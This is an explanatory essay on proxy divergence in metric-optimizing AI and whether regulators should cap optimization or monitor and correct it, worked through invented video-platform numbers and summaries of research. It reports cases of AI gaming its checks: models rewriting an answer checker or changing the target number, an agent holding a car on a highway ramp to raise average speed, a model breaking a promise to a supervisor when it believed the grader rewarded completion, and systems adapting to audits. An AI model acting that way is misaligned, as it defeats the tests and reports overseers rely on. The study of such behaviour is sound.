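# Precaution or Adaptation: How the Shape of Proxy Divergence Should Guide Rules for AI That Optimizes Metrics

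## What is proxy divergence, and why does its shape matter to a regulator?

Proxy divergence is the gap between the benefit a measurement seems to show and the benefit people actually get, once somebody tries to improve the measurement. AI systems often work by optimizing a number. A video service ranks clips to increase the minutes people watch, and a lender's model picks borrowers to keep the default rate low. Operators use these numbers because they can count them and because the numbers have tended to move with something harder to count, such as whether viewers are glad they watched.

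The *target* is what people actually want, such as users' lasting satisfaction. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity a system optimizes instead, such as watch time. *Optimization intensity* is how hard the operator pushes the system to raise the proxy. *Divergence* is the target value one would predict from the proxy if their old relationship still held, minus the target value actually delivered. Outcomes can improve despite some divergence. If the predicted satisfaction is 48 units and viewers get 40, they may still be much better off than before.

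YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. Its early recommendation software favored videos that attracted clicks. According to YouTube's 2021 account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company learned in 2011 that viewers don't always watch what they click on: someone looking for tennis highlights might click on several misleading thumbnails in a row, and each click would count as a success. YouTube added watch time to the ranking in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change. In a post that August, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told video makers that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers. By 2021 it had qualified this claim, because people also stay up late watching random videos they later regret. It now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos that earn four or five, and trains a model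 to predict how other viewers would have rated them. The ratings are also a proxy, since YouTube does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat just because a viewer loved it.

The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the idea to any optimizer whose proxy diverges from its goal. They say the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they think the law is especially important for AI.

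### Smooth divergence and thresholds

The most basic mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe is gradual, although Goodhart's word "collapse" suggests something sudden. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the cases with the highest proxy scores then selects for high noise as well as a high goal value, so the goal falls short of the score. If goal and noise both follow bell curves centered on zero, with the same spread, the expected shortfall is half the score, so it grows steadily from 1 point at a score of 2 to 5 points at a score of 10. Every inexact measure contains some noise, so none avoids this effect entirely.

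In what they call a "change in regime," by contrast, the proxy follows the goal by one formula up to a boundary and by another beyond it. Their example is wind, whose speed varies with height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. A formula learned correctly near the ground fails higher up, and more measurements near the ground would not have revealed the failure. In an intermediate case, a simplified formula leaves out terms that are too small to notice in ordinary data, and optimization moves the system toward regions where those terms are large. The gap between proxy and goal then grows without a jump, but early data make it look smaller than it will become.

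These mechanisms matter to a regulator mainly because of the curve they produce. Divergence is *smooth* when it grows gradually with intensity, so that a small rise in intensity adds little harm. A *threshold* is a level of intensity past which divergence jumps. It is reversible if lowering the intensity closes the gap, and irreversible if the loss remains. For example, a ranking change might suddenly fill a video service with spam. The threshold is reversible if undoing the change removes the spam. It is irreversible if the spam has meanwhile driven careful video makers out of business, because restoring the old ranking will not bring them back.

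A *legal trigger*, by contrast, is a number in a law or company policy at which duties begin. Lawmakers can set it at any value, even if nothing else changes at that point.

### A video platform with invented numbers

Consider a video platform that tunes its ranking to watch time at intensity x, which runs from 0 to 10. The target is viewers' lasting satisfaction, in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented for illustration and describe no actual company. The proxy promises a target value of

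G(x) = 10x − x²/2.

The first unit of intensity adds 9.5 to the promise and the last adds only 0.5, so returns would diminish even if watch time were a perfect proxy. But the promise keeps rising until x = 10, where it reaches 50, so someone looking only at the proxy would never see a reason to stop.

In the smooth case, divergence is x²/8, so viewers get 10x − x²/2 − x²/8, or 10x − 5x²/8. As intensity rises, the promise grows at a rate of 10 − x and the divergence at a rate of x/4. These rates are equal at x = 8, where delivered value peaks at 40. The peak is quite flat. Going one unit too far, to 9, lowers delivered value by about 0.6, and going to 10 lowers it by 2.5.

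In the threshold case, divergence is zero up to some level T and then jumps to a permanent 30. Nobody knows T, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10. Suppose T is 7. At x = 7 the platform delivers the full proxy value, 45.5, but at x = 7.1 it delivers only 15.8. If the operator then retreats to x = 6, viewers get 12, although the same setting gave them 42 before the crossing. Retreating would restore the 42 if the threshold were reversible, but here the 30 is lost at every setting, so retreating only reduces the remaining benefit.

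| Intensity x | Promised value | Delivered, smooth case | Delivered, threshold not crossed | Delivered, permanent threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 17.5 | 18 | −12 (after retreat) |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 2 (after retreat) |
| 6 | 42 | 37.5 | 42 | 12 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 48 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 (only if T is exactly 10) | 20 |

The dangerous case, a platform with a threshold, looks safer than the smooth one until it crosses that threshold. At x = 6, a regulator with perfect instruments would measure a divergence of 4.5 on the smooth platform and none on a platform still below its threshold. The regulator could also fit a curve to the smooth platform's growing gap to help predict later divergence, whereas finding no divergence below a threshold shows only that the threshold is somewhere higher.

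### Adaptive governance and precaution

Regulators of AI have to act while the evidence is still coming in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Adaptive governance and precaution are two responses to this dilemma.

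*Adaptive governance* means rules that permit an activity, measure its effects and change on a planned cycle. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a 2026 paper, describes the approach as acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties openly, monitoring outcomes and revising controls as evidence accumulates. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) reserve the term "Planned Adaptation" for programs that commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and gather new evidence for that review. They examined 32 American initiatives for reviewing regulations, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found that only five qualified. Several agencies changed rules without learning much about their effects, while others studied their rules but didn't change them. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a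 series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led to an adjustment.

The best-developed program in the survey concerns air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years. The agency has missed that schedule, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led courts to order them. Even so, the reviews led it to tighten some standards, relax others, and shift its focus from visible smoke to the much finer particles that do more damage to health. Planned revision can therefore work, but it takes years, which may be a long time in the life of a ranking algorithm.

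*Precaution* means restricting an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, because the harm could be serious or irreversible. One precautionary tool is a *cap*, a fixed upper limit on optimization intensity or on something that stands in for it. The *margin* is the distance between the permitted intensity and the level at which the regulator believes a threshold lies. If the platform's regulator believed T was 7 and set a cap at 5, the margin would be 2.

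The many versions of the precautionary principle require very different things. The classic weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 does not oblige governments to act regardless of cost, and it leaves open who has to prove what.

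The standard strong version came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces the group's statement, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, does not mention cost, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. On the video platform, a weak principle would let a regulator cap x at reasonable cost without first proving that a threshold exists, while a strong one would require the operator to show that its ranking is safe before using it.

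In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand unambiguous evidence before acting. He rejects the strong version because inaction and regulation both carry risks, so the principle gives no direction. For example, if the platform were forbidden to rank by watch time, it might return to ranking by clicks, which would bring back the misleading thumbnails that watch time was meant to discourage. A regulator who took the strong principle literally would have to forbid that as well. Sunstein concedes that much depends on what the party with the burden of proof must show. His objection is weaker against a cap aimed at a specific, plausible and permanent loss, provided that the regulator also counts the benefits lost to the cap.

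A regulator can combine precaution and adaptation by setting a cap today under the weak principle and committing to review it in a year.

### The simple rule

The distinction between the two curves suggests a simple rule that smooth divergence favors monitoring and correction, while a threshold favors caps and margins. In the smooth case, a regulator who lets the platform go to x = 10 and then pulls it back to 8 loses 2.5 for as long as the mistake lasts. In the permanent threshold case, the platform loses 30 and no later decision recovers it. But caution can also lose value. *Regret* is the value lost by a choice compared with the best choice for the case that turns out to be true. A cap at x = 4 avoids every possible threshold, but if divergence was smooth all along, it delivers 30 where 40 was available, a regret of 10.

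The rule may still rely too much on shape. Reversibility matters separately and can favor the opposite policy. If a threshold is reversible and the operator notices the jump within a day, crossing it causes only one day of harm and reveals where the threshold is, which is an argument for monitoring. Smooth divergence can do permanent harm if each small rise in intensity drives away a few more video makers for good. Few may be left by the time the regulator lowers x.

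Speed and lag blur the distinction further. *Lag* is the time from when a harm begins to when it is detected and corrected. Suppose the platform starts at x = 4 and raises intensity by one unit a month, and any harm takes six months to find and correct. The platform will reach x = 10, past every possible value of T, before any correction could take effect. A steep curve can cause similar trouble without a threshold. If divergence climbs smoothly from 0 to 30 between x = 7 and x = 7.2, a regulator who checks after each full unit of intensity will see a jump.

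Monitoring also depends on the correction pushing in the right direction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 field experiment, gives some reason to doubt that it will. A platform temporarily changed what its recommender showed people as part of a digital well-being campaign. The recommender learned from users' responses to the unfamiliar content, and the evidence suggested that its updated policy matched content to users better and raised engagement. The study calls this an "algorithmic nudge reversal" because the system's own learning reversed the campaign's intended direction. It measured engagement and does not show whether users ended up worse off. A regulator who orders a correction to a system that keeps learning would therefore have to measure the target again afterwards, and the time this takes is part of the lag.

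## What does the evidence say about the shape?

Drawing a divergence curve requires measuring the target, but platforms use proxies such as watch time largely because targets such as lasting satisfaction are hard to measure. Researchers therefore use artificial setups in which they can compute the target, or a stand-in for it, and hide it from the system during training. They then optimize the proxy harder and plot both the proxy and the target. Some of the curves bend gently and others drop suddenly.

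### A smooth rise and fall

The best-known smooth curves come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then tune a chatbot to score well with it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when this tuning goes too far. Asking people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimize against a smaller model and measure the gold score at any point.

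They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured intensity by KL divergence, a statistic for how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. (Despite its name, it is not the gap between proxy and target.) Writing d for the square root of KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

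best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score climbs at first and β how strongly overoptimization drags it back.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β. The smooth video platform's delivered value, 10x − 5x²/8, has the same form with α = 10 and β = 5/8, so it peaks at 10 ÷ (2 × 5/8) = 8, as before. At twice their respective peak distances, the best-of-n curve is back at zero, while the reinforcement-learning curve still has about 61 percent of its peak value.

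Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. An adaptive regulator would hope for this kind of regularity, because early measurements predicted later harm.

Random noise of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe can't explain the whole curve, because with well-behaved noise the gold score would stay below the proxy score but keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

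The reinforcement-learning formula also seems to apply to other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the target. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

However, KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare intensity between methods, because the same value can mean hard optimization in one system and mild optimization in another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did, both to improve the gold score and to overshoot. A change of style that affects neither score can raise KL divergence without optimizing anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, May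 2026) also supports this caution. It derived the largest reward gain possible at a given KL divergence and showed that this limit does not follow the square root of the divergence. In its experiments, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while two common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short.

Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating too far. Their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, but the researchers thought it plausible that stronger models would, and that this might cause sudden breaks in the smooth trend.

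### Four sharp drops

Sudden changes had already appeared in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and compared the proxy reward with the true one. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. The fall was sharp for three traffic proxies and a Covid proxy that ignored political cost, but not for the insulin proxy.

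In one of the traffic cases, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small agents controlling a car on the ramp learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. The average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

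Average speed and average journey time can rise together, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten cars each have one kilometer to go. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 meters per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it waits ten minutes, the other nine drive at 25 meters per second and arrive in 40 seconds. While it waits, the average speed, counting the stopped car, is 22.5 meters per second, an eighth higher than if it had merged. But the average journey takes 100 seconds, which is twice as long.

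The change was probably sudden because a car either merges or doesn't. It can merge a little more slowly, but an agent that discovers the advantage of stopping switches to a different strategy. Gao and colleagues' language models produced text, which can always be slightly longer or more flattering, and this may be one reason their curves were smooth.

A regulator who screens proxies beforehand by checking whether they rise and fall with the target could still miss bad ones. The check would have worked in the highway case, where average speed was negatively correlated with the true reward. But Pan and colleagues found no other negative correlation in the environments they tested. Agents also exploited some proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward, though not those with very high correlations.

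### When reward hacking begins

More recent experiments follow a single model through training and try to identify when *reward hacking* begins, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which one language model grades another's answers against a written list of criteria. They planted a known bias in the grading by giving a bonus to answers that contained certain words, a polite blessing or self-praise, or that used a particular format. They also recorded the grade without the bonus, so they could track how the two grades diverged.

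They ran eight combinations of bias and training data, and hacking appeared in six. They defined its onset as the first step where two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the grades and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and reported the range of onset steps.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Main onset date (step) | Range of dates | Width in steps |
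|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

Wang and colleagues describe the emergence of hacking as "gradual rather than abrupt" in the main text. This fits the last row well, but they report in the appendix that the three health runs had sharper transitions. The narrowest transition is hard to tell from a jump, because they averaged each measurement over a five-step window, which can by itself spread an instantaneous jump over four steps. But their levels cover only part of the rise. The highest level requires the feature in 30 percent of high-scoring answers, and in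 most runs the feature kept spreading quickly for about another hundred steps. The rise can fairly be called gradual if one checks every step and abrupt if one checks every hundred.

Onset also varies between runs that look alike. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which models were trained on programming problems with loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs were hacks. Onset shifted with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it differed between repeated runs with identical settings. Models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset earlier. The timing was still fairly predictable. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical onset for new settings with an error of 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from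 five actual runs. But those ten runs used the same problems and training environment, so the result is little help in predicting onset for a loophole that nobody has seen a model exploit.

A small difference in a model's history can determine whether divergence begins at all. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must combine given numbers to make a target number, but it can also edit the program that checks its answer. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, one model rewrote the checker to accept anything, while another changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Because the task is arithmetic, the researchers knew the true success rate exactly.

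Only two of eight models learned to cheat when researchers trained them with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not cheated before began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating in over 96 percent of cases. When the researchers repeated that model's training without the cheating examples, its cheating stayed near zero. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated even with the cheating examples included. So a threshold found in one model may not exist in another, or may appear after a slight change in the training data.

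Khalifa and colleagues also used smaller models to vary the share of cheating examples. With 5 percent, cheating rose later than with 10 or 20 percent, and in two of three models it leveled off at a lower level.

### Reward-seeking across one training run

All these experiments rely on the proxy and the target visibly diverging. A model might instead learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which would go unnoticed as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.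 The more the two copies' behavior differs, the more the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

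This shows a large change but not its shape, because two points fit a steady climb as well as a jump. Højmark and colleagues compared four stages on a broader measure based on coding style, averaged over 14 coding tests. The average tendency to side with the grader trended upward, with mixed results on some of the tests. Four points are still not many for telling a steady climb from a jump.

If a model is honest because it thinks the grader rewards honesty, ordinary tests will show no divergence at any intensity. Divergence may then appear suddenly when the grading changes, even if the underlying tendency grew slowly.

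### Why the same system can look smooth or abrupt

The apparent shape of the divergence depends heavily on the horizontal axis. A plot against training steps follows one model as it changes gradually, while a plot against model size compares separately trained agents. The large highway agent may have drifted toward stopping its car over many training steps, but a plot against size would show only that small agents merge and large ones do not. Rescaling an axis can also change the apparent shape. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 60,000 raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so a decline that is steep when plotted against d would look almost flat against the number of answers.

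Averaging tends to hide jumps. Suppose many copies of the threshold video platform each lose 30 at their own T, with the thresholds spread evenly from 4 to 10. At x = 7 half of them have crossed, so the average divergence is 15. The average rises in a straight line from 0 to 30, although no single platform follows that line. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in skills when they trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random starting points. Runs tended either to succeed or to fail. As model size increased, the most common result jumped while the average rose more gradually. For a regulator, this means that a threshold may be a range of sizes over which failure becomes more likely, and that one safe run does not guarantee that the next will be safe.

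Scoring can also create jumps. If a system's answers get worse slowly and evenly, a pass/fail test may show no change until most of them fall below the pass mark at about the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this can make AI abilities appear to change suddenly. Scoring does not explain every jump, however. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they used a continuous score, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a tipping point in test performance remained under continuous measures. These studies concern what models can do, not divergence, but the same measurement problems apply.

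Finally, widely spaced measurements can make a steep slope look like a jump, and they can also miss a change of direction. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to program tried to cheat and failed for about ten steps, went back to solving the problems properly until about step 25, and then cheated successfully. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with both models. An inspector who checked only at steps 5 and 20 would have concluded that the problem was going away.

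Both shapes occur, and which one a regulator sees depends partly on how large a step the operator takes between measurements. All of this evidence comes from laboratory systems, not societies.

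## When is it enough to monitor and correct?

When divergence is smooth, a regulator can find the best intensity without knowing it in advance, by measuring the target at two nearby settings and moving toward the better one. On the smooth video platform, viewers get 30 units of satisfaction at x = 4 and 34.4 at x = 5, so the operator should increase the intensity. At x = 9 they get 39.4 and at x = 10 only 37.5, so the operator should reduce it. The local slope gives the direction of the peak, at x = 8, from either side.

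Near the peak the differences become hard to detect, but mistakes there are also cheap. If the platform misses the peak by e, so that x = 8 + e, the delivered value is

10(8 + e) − 5(8 + e)²/8 = 40 − 0.625e².

The terms linear in e cancel, so the loss grows only with the square of the error. Overshooting by half a unit loses about 0.16, a quarter of the loss from overshooting by a whole unit. If the regulator's survey can't reliably detect differences smaller than 1, the regulator can't distinguish x = 7 from x = 8, but a platform that stays at 7 loses less than 2 percent of the best possible value. If the curve bent ten times as sharply, a one-unit error would lose 6.25.

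### Overshoot

Regulators usually act late. Suppose the platform raises intensity by 0.25 per quarter and passes x = 8 without anyone noticing. Researchers need time to survey viewers, officials to study the results, and the platform to change its software. The overshoot is the pace of intensification multiplied by this lag. If the lag is four quarters, the platform reaches x = 9 before the correction takes effect, an overshoot of 1, and by then it is losing 0.625 per quarter. At double the pace, the overshoot is 2 and the loss is 2.5 per quarter.

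Viewers also lose out while the overshoot grows. After t quarters at pace p, the overshoot is pt and the loss is 0.625p²t² per quarter, so the total loss over a lag of L quarters is 0.625p²L³/3.

| Pace per quarter | Lag in quarters | Overshoot | Loss per quarter when corrected | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
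| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.4 |

Doubling the pace quadruples the total loss, but doubling the lag makes it eight times as large, because the platform goes further wrong and stays wrong for longer. A regulator who can halve either the pace or the lag should therefore halve the lag.

Old information can also make a regulator correct too much. Suppose the regulator learns that x = 8 was the peak a year after the platform passed it, and orders the platform to come down by 0.25 per quarter. A year later the platform is back at 8, but the newest measurements still describe x = 9, so the order stands until the platform reaches 7. The regulator then reverses the order, again a year late, and the platform keeps swinging between 7 and 9 indefinitely. Even so, the loss never exceeds 0.625 per quarter and averages about 0.2, so a regulator who is always a year behind still secures about 99 percent of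 the best value.

### What correction requires

This reassuring result depends on four assumptions. One is that the regulator measures the target independently of the proxy. A regulator who relied on watch time alone would let the platform go all the way to x = 10. Even partial independence helps a good deal. If a survey misses half of the divergence, perhaps because it doesn't reach the most dissatisfied viewers, who have left, the regulator will think the best setting is about 8.9. Choosing that setting leads to a loss of 0.5 per quarter, compared with 2.5 from trusting the proxy entirely.

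Correction must also be faster than drift. The operator may keep increasing the intensity of optimization, or the best setting may move as audiences and video makers change. The recommender undid a well-being campaign by learning from users' responses, so an order to reduce intensity may not reduce it for long either.

The harm must also be reversible. The table assumes that everything returns to normal once the platform is back at x = 8. Suppose each quarter above 8 permanently drives away video makers whose work was worth 0.1 per quarter to viewers. The four-quarter overshoot in the first row then leaves a permanent loss of 0.4 per quarter. Over ten years that adds up to 16, about twenty times the loss from the overshoot itself.

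Finally, somebody must have the authority to act on the measurements and must use it, or the lag will continue indefinitely, however good the monitoring. The American highway safety agency studied its old rules without adjusting them, which may be normal. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), agreement on rules is so hard to reach that governments tend to leave existing ones alone even when new evidence suggests a change.

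### Measuring the target

Outsiders can measure something close to the target on a real platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now called X. The platform's algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

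Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the engagement ranking raised the proxy, the time people spent on the platform. But Milli and colleagues found that it barely improved the target, how much users liked the tweets they were shown. Compared with the newest tweets, users liked the ranking's choices only 0.06 standard deviations more, and they liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less. The chosen tweets also expressed considerably more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

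The audit compared the ranking with no ranking at all, at one moment, which doesn't give a regulator enough information. On the invented platform, viewers get nothing at x = 0 and 39.4 at x = 9, so an on/off comparison at x = 9 would strongly favor the ranking even though the regulator ought to lower x. Finding the local slope means testing nearby settings, such as 8 and 9, on comparable groups of users, which usually requires the platform's cooperation.

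The social network Bluesky has an open design that lets researchers build their own feeds. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The researchers surveyed users every week.

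The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the newest-first feed. The difference grew even though the type of ranking stayed the same, so a regulator's October audit would have been out of date by December. The experiment also suggests that a feed can be corrected without making it less enjoyable. After the election, users of the feed that held back extreme posters reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is too short to show whether the enjoyment lasts.

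Regulators also have to decide which target to measure. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports on a study in which 715 X users completed a survey about their values, such as humility and hedonism. X's algorithm amplified posts that conflicted with a user's values more than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked feeds by the values users wanted to see, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. These results look worse for engagement ranking than the slight overall preference that Milli and colleagues found, partly because users can be glad to see a post without sharing its values.

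Giving people what they say they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, a regulator who adopted this target without further checks might make feeds more one-sided.

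The fieldwork took only 17 days. Milli and colleagues first posted their results that May and published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Measuring the target was clearly not the slowest step, although a regulator need not wait for a journal to publish the results.

### Adaptive regulation as the default

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, argues for making adaptive rules the default because regulators know least about a technology when it is new, and the technology keeps changing after they write their rules. Regular reviews let them use what they learn. The paper recommends additional measures in two situations. If a technology could cause extreme harm, regulators should describe that harm and plan for it before it appears. If companies or their systems may work around a rule, regulators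 should also prepare to deal with any harm the rule fails to prevent.

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, use the European Union's AI Act to illustrate the drawback of fixed rules. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and organized it around the uses of AI systems, so general-purpose models, which have no single use, did not fit. Lawmakers could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the Act. If the models had become popular a few years later, the law might have been largely ineffective against them. Reuel and Undheim want permanent government committees that regularly consult outside experts, scheduled rounds of revision, and a shorter legal procedure for changes that a committee recommends.

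They also concede that frequent revision can make oversight shallow, leave businesses unsure what the rules will be, and give industry too much influence. Their remedies include reviews by independent boards, time set aside for deeper analysis, and transitions in which both old and new rules are valid. These seem sensible, but most take time. If deeper analysis adds two quarters to a four-quarter lag on the video platform, the overshoot at the slower pace grows from 1 to 1.5, and the loss per quarter at the moment of correction from 0.625 to 1.4. These are modest increases to accept for avoiding a correction in the wrong direction. At double the pace, though, the platform would reach x = 10 after four quarters, before the analysis had begun.

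### When the audit becomes a target

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* that adaptive governance assumes its measurements will stay accurate enough to guide each adjustment. They consider this assumption untenable for AI, because developers and their models adapt to any test that matters to them. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. AI models may learn to do the same without anyone telling them to. Standard benchmark questions have also leaked into the training data of several language models, making it hard to know whether a higher score means a better model.

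On the video platform, the regulator's survey would become a second proxy once the operator started training its ranking to raise the survey scores. The survey might detect all the divergence in its first year, half in the third and none in the fifth. A regulator who trusted it throughout would let intensity rise from 8 to 8.9 and then to 10, while the scores stayed excellent.

Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators check the measures as well as the systems. Regulators would use several measures that are hard to improve together, employ evaluators with different incentives, and let each measure lapse unless somebody shows that it still tracks what it should. They would be suspicious when scores suddenly reach the maximum, when all the leading systems score about the same, or when scores improve but real outcomes don't.

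These precautions seem worthwhile, but the claim that every measure must decay is stronger than the examples support. The leaked benchmarks were public, and Volkswagen could recognize an emissions test because the test followed a known procedure. A platform would find it harder to adapt to a survey of randomly chosen users if it did not know their identities or the questions. The regulator could tell the platform that satisfaction falls between settings 8 and 9 without handing over the individual answers, which the platform could use as training data. The regulator would have to keep replacing the questions, since the platform could eventually infer them from the corrections. Audits therefore have a running cost, and laws that require an audit, as some already do, should also fund its replacement.

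### Can rules keep up?

Another objection is that AI improves too quickly for any cycle of review. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

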